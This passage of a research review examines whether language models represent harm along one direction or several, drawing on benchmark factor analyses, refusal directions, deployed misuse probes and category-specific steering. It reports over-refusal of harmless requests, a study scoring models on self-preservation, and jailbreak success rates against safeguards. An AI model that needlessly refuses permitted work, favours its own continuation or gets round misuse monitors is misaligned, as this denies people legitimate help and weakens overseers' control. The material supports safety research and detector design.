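Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. The label "contextual harm" is doubtful, because AdvBench consists of plain, direct requests. In the table, each scoring method appears under only one factor, so the factors may partly reflect the scoring. A search for set phrases can miss refusals with unusual wording, so two benchmarks scored this way could correlate because of how models phrase refusals. Scoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would test this explanation.

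The number of factors is also uncertain. Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data, supported three factors in one version and two in another. RMSEA never reached a good value. When the researchers fitted models directly to the individual items, BIC was best with two dimensions, while held-out prediction improved greatly with the second dimension, less with the third and little with the fourth. They treat only the need for at least two dimensions as secure.

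### More than one dimension within HarmBench

All of HarmBench's prompts ask for something a model should refuse, so a single tendency to refuse might well explain the answers. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench prompts. The answers came from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, and an answer passed only if both language-model judges gave it a perfect score.

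HarmBench groups its prompts by form and by subject. Its 199 standard prompts are direct requests, its 99 contextual prompts place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 are requests for copyrighted text. The subjects fall into seven domains, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models that had a single ability with models that had a separate ability for each form or each domain.

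| Model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, items differ in discrimination | 0.470 |
| One ability, equal discriminations | 0.330 |
| One ability, with a minimum pass probability | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, items not assigned in advance | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three abilities, by form | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, by subject | 0.255 |

The figure of 0.470 overstates the evidence against a single ability. The model that produced it includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, yet it fitted even the training data worse, so something probably went wrong in the fitting. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The model with three abilities did better in all five splits of the data into training and test cells.

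This rejects a single dimension, but the improvement is modest. Predicting the average pass rate of 67% for every answer would give a loss of about 0.63. A model with one ability and differences between items roughly halves that loss. Using three abilities instead of one raises the typical probability given to the actual answer from 72% to 77%.

Dividing prompts by subject instead of form reduced the loss by only 0.003, and the three forms scored better on both BIC and AIC, a similar criterion. The domains other than copyright mostly had correlations between 0.65 and 0.85. If all of them correlated at 0.75, a higher-order model would give each a loading of 0.87 on a strong general factor, which would explain 75% of each domain's variance and leave 25% specific to that domain.

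Standard and contextual prompts correlated at 0.785, while copyright prompts correlated at 0.451 with standard prompts and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs because a model can reproduce a text only if it memorised it in training. A model that memorised few song lyrics can pass without recognising any harm. When the researchers removed the copyright prompts, separating standard from contextual prompts still lowered the loss slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278.

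The researchers also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall ability and found that they still differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, the models differed on only one item. The overall score probably mixes abilities that the two companies' models have in different proportions. But the separate scores come partly from the items being tested, so matching on them could also hide real differences between the companies.

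### Why the studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues | *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, in 61 configurations | 81 | 134 |
| Prompts | 315, in ten languages | 398, in English | about 5,000, from eight benchmarks |
| Behaviour besides refusing harm | none | copying protected text | over-refusal and truthfulness |
| Scoring | one judge | two judges | several methods |
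| Result | ratio of 7.37 | more than one dimension | three factors |

Part of the disagreement comes from the criteria. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one dimension dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether more dimensions improve prediction, and both answers can be yes for the same data. But the criteria don't explain all of the disagreement. In the eight-benchmark study, the first factor explained 47% of the variance and the second 22%, a ratio of about 2, which would fail even the lenient rule.

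The content of the tests seems to matter more than the number of languages, since MultiJail and XSafety both use ten languages and gave very different ratios. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and there is little reason to expect this to depend on how readily it refuses. Results on copyright prompts similarly depend on what the model has memorized. Neither result shows that violence and fraud are separate kinds of harm for a model.

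The choice of models also affects the results of a factor analysis. Zhang's 61 configurations are 16 models run with up to four sampling settings, and the settings barely changed a model's estimated ability. The four Grok models gave unsafe answers 5.3% to 28.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% to 11.8% for the others. If one family does worse on every kind of harm, all kinds will correlate across the full set of models, even if they are unrelated within each family. A larger and more varied set of models is more likely to reveal strengths and weaknesses on specific kinds of harm.

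*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), however, found a general factor across a wide range of behaviour. It tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and resistance to jailbreaks. Self-preservation was the main exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor. A single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every behaviour on the same five-point scale, which may have strengthened the general factor. Conversely, differences in scoring methods may have split the eight benchmarks into separate factors.

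### Differences between models and structure within one

None of these studies examined a model's internal representations. Their factors describe how models differ, and each model has only one value of θ. That value can help explain why one model refuses more than another, but it can't show how a model recognises fraud or whether the model uses the same representation for violence.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this argument about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). They describe simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which some individuals had a one-factor structure, some had a two-factor structure and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the group very well, even when most individuals had some other structure. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives a similar example from real data, in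 which more fearful people also avoided more, but fear and avoidance were unrelated or negatively related within some individuals. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues warn against inferring a general intelligence module in the brain from a general factor across people.

Factor analysis can find a single behavioural factor across language models even when every model has many separate harm directions. This can happen in the earlier example, where companies differ in how much safety training they do overall. Suppose overall training accounts for 80% of the variance in how strongly models detect each of nine kinds of harm, and the rest is independent for each kind. Detection strengths for any two kinds then correlate at 0.8. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 7.4 and the others are 0.2, a ratio of 37. Removing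 the violence direction from any one of these models would still not affect its detection of fraud.

The common cause can even lie outside the model. HELM Safety lists two of IBM's Granite models both with and without Guardian, a separate safety filter. Adding a filter could raise refusals for every kind of harm, and so strengthen a general factor, without changing the model's activations.

Conversely, behaviour can show several factors even if every model has only one harm direction. Suppose each model refuses when a request's projection onto that direction passes a threshold. Suppose also that models differ in strictness, which sets the threshold, and in reading skill, which determines how well they notice a harmful request inside a long scenario. Refusal of standard prompts then depends only on strictness, while refusal of contextual prompts depends on strictness plus reading skill. If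 the two traits are independent and the variance of reading skill is 62% of the variance of strictness, the two kinds of score correlate at 0.785, the value that Stewart and colleagues found. Their two factors would then reflect real differences between models, but not separate representations of harm.

Factor analysis also misses anything that all the models share. If every model refused all requests about child abuse through a dedicated mechanism, scores on those items would not vary between models, so the items could not contribute to any factor. The eight-benchmark study removed 188 items, mostly or entirely because they had no variation or no answers. Stewart and colleagues excluded three of HELM Safety's datasets because nearly every model passed nearly every item.

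*What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) discusses Weinberger's objection to Borsboom and colleagues that a factor must act within individuals, here individual models, if it causes anything. Safety training suggests a partial answer. The amount of training a model received affects that model, so in one sense it is a cause within individuals. But it can act on many separate representations and need not correspond to a direction in any of them.

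Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found as independent validation of their result. That direction could explain their result: if safety training mainly strengthens one refusal mechanism, models with more of it should refuse all kinds of harm more often. But the examples above show that either finding could be true without the other. The decision to refuse can also combine separate signals for different harms, so a single refusal direction is weak support for the claim that models have no separate "safety circuits" for each topic. Zhang and colleagues also cite later work that found further refusal directions, and they expect some differences between kinds of harm to remain.

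The two studies also used different models. Arditi and colleagues altered activations in open models, while Zhang and colleagues tested models such as GPT, Claude and Grok only through their answers. Using open models for both could connect the two kinds of evidence. Borsboom and colleagues compare intelligence with height, where the link between individuals and groups is clear because platform shoes let a person reach the same shelf as someone taller. An equivalent test would estimate the general factor across many open models, then steer one of the less strict models slightly along its own refusal direction. If the direction and the factor correspond, the steered model's refusal rates for fraud, violence and privacy violations should all move towards those of a stricter model, in the proportions the factor predicts.

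## What each structure implies for detection and steering

Companies already use models' activations to catch misuse, so whether harmfulness has one direction or several matters in practice. It affects how a developer can best detect harmful requests, make a model more cautious in one area such as fraud, or stop it from refusing harmless requests.

| Task | One direction | Separate directions | General part plus specific parts |
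|---|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful requests | One detector covers every kind of harm | Each kind needs its own detector | Detectors should combine the general signal with each category's own |
| Add caution in one area | Use the topic to decide when to steer | Steer when that area's harm signal appears | Use the specific part to decide when to steer |
| Reduce needless refusals | Adjust one threshold | Adjust the detector that misfires | Find out which part misfires and adjust that |

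### An invented detection example

Suppose a model has one general signal for harm and one signal for each of ten categories of harm. On harmless requests, every signal averages 0 and varies independently with a variance of 1. Harmful requests in category A average 4 on the general signal and 1 on A's own signal, while those in category B average 1.5 on the general signal and 3 on B's own. These numbers are invented, but the steering experiments with category residuals suggest that fraud may be more like A and hate speech more like B. Suppose also that a developer can accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless requests.

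A detector that uses only the general signal needs a threshold of 2.33 to stay within this limit. At that threshold, it catches 95% of harmful requests in A but only 20% of those in B.

The developer could instead build a detector for each category that combines the general signal with the category's own. The detector for B weights the two signals in the ratio 1.5 to 3, so harmful requests in B average √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.35 on it. Those in A average √(4² + 1²) = 4.12 on their own detector. But any of the ten detectors can raise a false alarm, so if the 1% false-alarm rate is divided equally among them, each can have a rate of only 0.1%, which requires a threshold of 3.09. The detectors then catch 85% of the harmful requests in A and 60% of those in B.

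| Detectors | A caught | B caught |
|---|---|---|
| General signal only | 95% | 20% |
| Ten category detectors | 85% | 60% |
| General detector and ten category detectors, with half of the 1% each | at least 92% | at least 53% |
| 55 category detectors | 71% | 42% |

The stricter threshold loses more detections of A than the weak specific signal adds, but for B the specific signal adds many more than the threshold loses. If every harmful request belonged to A or B, the general detector would catch more in total only when A made up at least 79% of them. Even then, a developer might prefer category detectors if B's harms were more serious.

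Dividing the 1% equally among the ten detectors is cautious. They all use the general signal, so some of their false alarms fall on the same requests, and the combined rate is below 1%. The developer could measure the combined rate and lower the thresholds slightly. If harm were one direction, all ten detectors would be identical and would together flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, leaving most of the 1% unused.

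A developer who wrongly assumes that harm is one direction may not notice the mistake, because average scores can look good. In the example, the general detector's AUROC is 0.998 for A and 0.86 for B, and 0.93 on an equal mixture. The developer will see the failure only by measuring how much of each category the detector catches at the threshold in use. If the developer wrongly assumes separate directions, the category detectors will mostly flag the same requests, and stricter thresholds will bring little benefit. Relying only on category detectors also risks missing a new kind of harm that a general detector might have caught.

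A small difference in AUROC can mean a considerable difference in how many unsafe prompts a probe catches at low false-alarm rates. Sim and Park found that a probe combining several measurements from every layer had an AUROC only 0.014 higher than the best single-layer probe, but caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts at a 3% false-alarm rate.

Category detectors also concentrate their false alarms on harmless requests about the same subject. Suppose harmless questions on B's topic average 1.5 on B's own signal, perhaps because the signal partly reflects the topic. B's detector then flags 4% of them, forty times its intended rate, while the general detector still flags 1%. If B were cybercrime, many of the wrongly flagged requests would come from people who defend computer systems.

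### General detectors

Zhao and colleagues built a general detector, Latent Guard, from their comparison of a request's representation at the last token of the instruction with those of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Across several kinds of jailbreak, it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harm. Because Latent Guard measures harmfulness instead of refusal, it can flag harmful requests that the model is about to answer and identify harmless ones that the model is about to refuse.

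A detector's average score can hide poor performance on some datasets. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) computed one harm direction at each layer and trained a small classifier on how a prompt's projection onto these directions changes from layer to layer. They measured performance with F1, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. In OLMo2-7B, the classifier scored 98.4 on a jailbreak benchmark, compared with 96.9 for the best of four separate guard models. It scored 74.6 on a collection of real chatbot conversations and 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the best guard model scored 78.9 and 81.5.

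This pattern could come from a general direction that misses some kinds of harm, or from differences in what each benchmark's labellers counted as harmful. Mohammad and Bayazıt also found that the harm signal typically appeared around layer 7 for jailbreaks but around layer 19 for social stereotypes. A detector that uses a single layer in the first half of the network might therefore miss stereotypes, even if a later layer represents jailbreaks and stereotypes in the same direction.

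### Probes in deployed models

The monitoring systems that companies have described usually cover one area of harm at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single linear probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, whose score is combined with the probe's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to get around the system and found one serious weakness.

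A second stage eases the trade-off between categories, because the first stage can then allow more false alarms. In the invented example, letting the general detector flag 5.5% of harmless requests instead of 1% raises the share of B it catches from 20% to 46%. The second stage then has to separate the real cases from the false alarms, including harmless requests that share a topic with harmful ones. In tests on an earlier model, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

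Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that a probe and a language model together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, even though the language model in the combined system checked fewer than 10% of requests. But existing types of probe did poorly on long prompts when trained only on short ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model and labelled each part of a conversation separately, so that the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful parts, while a language model monitoring the text caught 72.7%.

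Each of these systems uses one probe for a whole area of harm, but this isn't evidence that the area has only one direction. The main Gemini probe has ten attention heads, which can each respond to a different pattern. The Beam probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Either could combine many directions into one score. The Anthropic probe is linear, but a linear probe can also detect several unrelated directions tolerably well by adding them together.

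Anthropic also uses several probes within one area, cyber misuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new ones in a post about Claude Opus 4.6, and Cyber Security News reports that there are six. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three categories that the probes monitor, ranging from activities with almost no harmless purpose to ones with many legitimate uses. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to distinguish four levels of cyber risk. These classifiers don't cover fraud without a cyber element, and separate classifiers cover some of the subjects they leave out.

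These divisions reflect policy as much as how the models represent harm. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, so the right response depends on who is asking. Separate safeguards also let a company set different rules for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a verification programme for people who work in the life sciences and a planned one for those in cybersecurity. Even if harm were one direction, a single threshold on a general harm signal could not support separate rules for each field, so the use of several detectors is weak evidence about how models represent harm.

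### More caution in one area

Adding the same vector to every activation affects every request. Even if fraud had its own direction, adding it to the activations for a gardening question could make the model treat that question as fraudulent. To make a model more cautious about fraud alone, a developer also needs a condition for when to steer.

One method, CAST, compares an activation with patterns for chosen categories and adds a refusal vector only when they match. Detection is therefore specific to categories, while refusal is general. *SafeSteer* (2025) instead steers with a separate mean-difference vector for each category, each pointing from unsafe texts to matching safe ones.

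Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, combine separate detection with separate steering in a method called CAM-Steer. It covers seven categories from BeaverTails, including hate, privacy, self-harm and violence. For each category k, it measures how much more similar an activation is to the category's average unsafe activation than to its average safe one. It then converts this difference, mₖ, into a risk score:

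wₖ = (mₖ − αₖ)/βₖ, limited to the range 0 to 1

The constants αₖ and βₖ come from held-out examples of the category. CAM-Steer mixes the seven safety directions in proportion to their risk scores and rotates the activation towards the mixture without changing its length. If every score is zero, it leaves the activation unchanged.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of harmful requests that received a safe response from 72.4% to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues also tested simpler versions, which show how much the separate categories contribute:

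| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector and one direction | 87.9% | 88.0% | 96.2% |
| Separate detectors, directions mixed equally | 90.1% | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| Separate detectors, direction for the highest-risk category only | 90.6% | 93.1% | 97.3% |
| Full CAM-Steer | 92.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |

In Llama, one detector and one direction provided about three quarters of the improvement over the unsteered model. Treating the categories separately added another 4.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance with 1,400 test prompts. The added gain was 5.8 points in Qwen and only 1.3 in Gemma, which had little room to improve. These results are consistent with a large general component of harmfulness and useful category-specific ones. But seven detectors can also adapt better to differences in wording between categories, so the gain may not come from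 separate representations of harm.

Separate directions should be most useful for requests that involve several harms. On 628 such prompts, CAM-Steer raised Qwen's rate of safe responses from 83.3% to 88.9%. SafeSteer, which was given the correct categories, reached 87.3%. The two methods differ by only ten prompts, which could easily be chance. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) also found that, in image generators, category-specific vectors gave finer control than one global vector.

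Steering with a category's own vector can also make responses in that category less safe. In the Llama tests, SafeSteer raised the share of safe responses about hate from 71.5% to 91.0% but lowered the share about sexual content from 88.5% to 75.5%. SafeSteer is designed to produce safer answers instead of refusals, so it may have led the model to answer some requests it would otherwise have refused.

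### Why a narrow intervention spreads

If kinds of harm share a component, a detector for one will partly respond to the others. In the earlier example with shared parts of length 4 and specific parts of length 3, a fraud request projects to 5 on the fraud direction and a violent request to 3.2. Steering in proportion to this projection would affect violent requests 64% as strongly as fraud requests. A developer who wrongly assumed separate directions and steered the model to be more cautious about fraud would also make it more cautious about violence.

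Using only the part specific to fraud would solve this problem in the example, since violent requests project to 0 on it. But the signal for fraud would fall from 5 to 3, so the detector would miss more fraud. And if a category has almost no specific part, the detector may be able to detect only its topic. The developer would then have to accept more refusals of harmless questions about money, or combine the topic with the general harm signal.

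CAM-Steer's risk scores show that categories are hard to tell apart. Averaged over the three models, the AUROC for detecting whether a prompt involved a given category was between 0.74 and 0.86. For example, if we randomly pick one prompt that involves privacy violations and one that doesn't, the first might score higher only about four times in five. Some steering will therefore use the wrong category's direction. This may still produce a safe response, since many of the prompts in these tests involve some kind of harm, but the intervention is less specific than its name suggests.

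An intervention can affect requests it wasn't meant to affect, even when the detector is right. Later layers may turn a category-specific signal into a general harm signal, and different refusal directions have nearly the same effect when steering is strong. If the steering vector came from prompts with distinctive wording, it may also affect harmless requests with the same wording.

Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as changing its style, can also affect its refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) addresses this by finding the part of a steering vector that makes the model less safe and removing it before use, while keeping the intended effect. This suggests that developers should check every steering vector for effects on refusal.

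To detect spreading, a developer could measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests in every category before and after the intervention. If the intervention worked as intended, only refusals of harmful fraud requests would rise. If refusals of harmless fraud requests rose just as much, the intervention would be responding to the topic. If refusals of violent requests rose too, it would be acting on something the categories share.

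### Fewer needless refusals

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.2 1B refusing to help a student "smash" an exam. Raising the threshold for refusal might be a simple remedy if harm were one direction, but if categories differ, it could sharply reduce protection in those with a weak general signal. In the invented example, raising the general detector's threshold enough to cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of A that it catches from 95% to 82%, and the share of B from 20% to 6%. An average over all harmful requests could hide the loss in B.

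It is safer to improve the separation between harmful and harmless requests than to accept more of both. *HARC* does this by fine-tuning a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals move together. For a harmful prompt, part of the training loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the activation's cosines with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level that both should reach. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive cosine with either direction. HARC applies the same idea to the model's responses, because the harm signal sometimes appears only once the model has begun to write a harmful answer. Further terms teach the model to refuse harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

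| Model and method | Successful attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless CoCoNot prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| With CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| With HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
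| With CAST | 58.9% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| With HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Average performance on tests of general ability stayed about the same with HARC. The results are good evidence that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests, but weaker evidence that linking the two directions is the reason. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same prompts but lacked HARC's term for keeping harmless answers close to the original, and that term alone might prevent many needless refusals.

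HARC was least effective against requests disguised as programming tasks, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. The scarcity of such prompts in the training data is a more likely reason than the one the paper gives, which is that the prompts are nearly at right angles to both directions and so the loss has little effect on them. The gradient of a cosine is largest at right angles, so being there should not weaken the loss's effect.

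HARC uses one general harmfulness direction, computed from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from another collection. If this direction misses much of the harm in hate speech, the training may do less to link hate speech to refusal. The main results are not broken down by kind of harm, so they don't show whether this happens. A natural comparison would be to compute a separate direction for each category and apply the same loss to all of them.

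Conditional steering can also limit needless refusals, but how well it does so depends heavily on the condition. CAST made Llama refuse more than twice as many harmless XSTest prompts as before. In CAM-Steer's tests, steering with a fixed vector reduced Llama's score on XSTest's safe prompts to 85.0%, while Llama scored 96.0% with CAM-Steer. CAM-Steer changed the activations for 3.8% of the ordinary prompts given to Llama, none of those given to Qwen, and 16.2% of those given to Gemma, though the changes to Gemma's activations were mostly weak.

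Safety training may cause some needless refusals by teaching the model to repeat a few stock phrases. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with different proportions of safety examples. As the proportion rose from 0% to 40%, the rate of needless refusals rose from 63% to 84% and the variance in activations became concentrated in fewer components. Adding a penalty for this concentration reduced the rate by more than 35 percentage points, while the model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts. The starting rate of 63% is high for a model trained without safety examples, so the measure may include more than ordinary refusals. The concentration could also come from the repeated phrases alone, without any change in how the model represents different kinds of harm.
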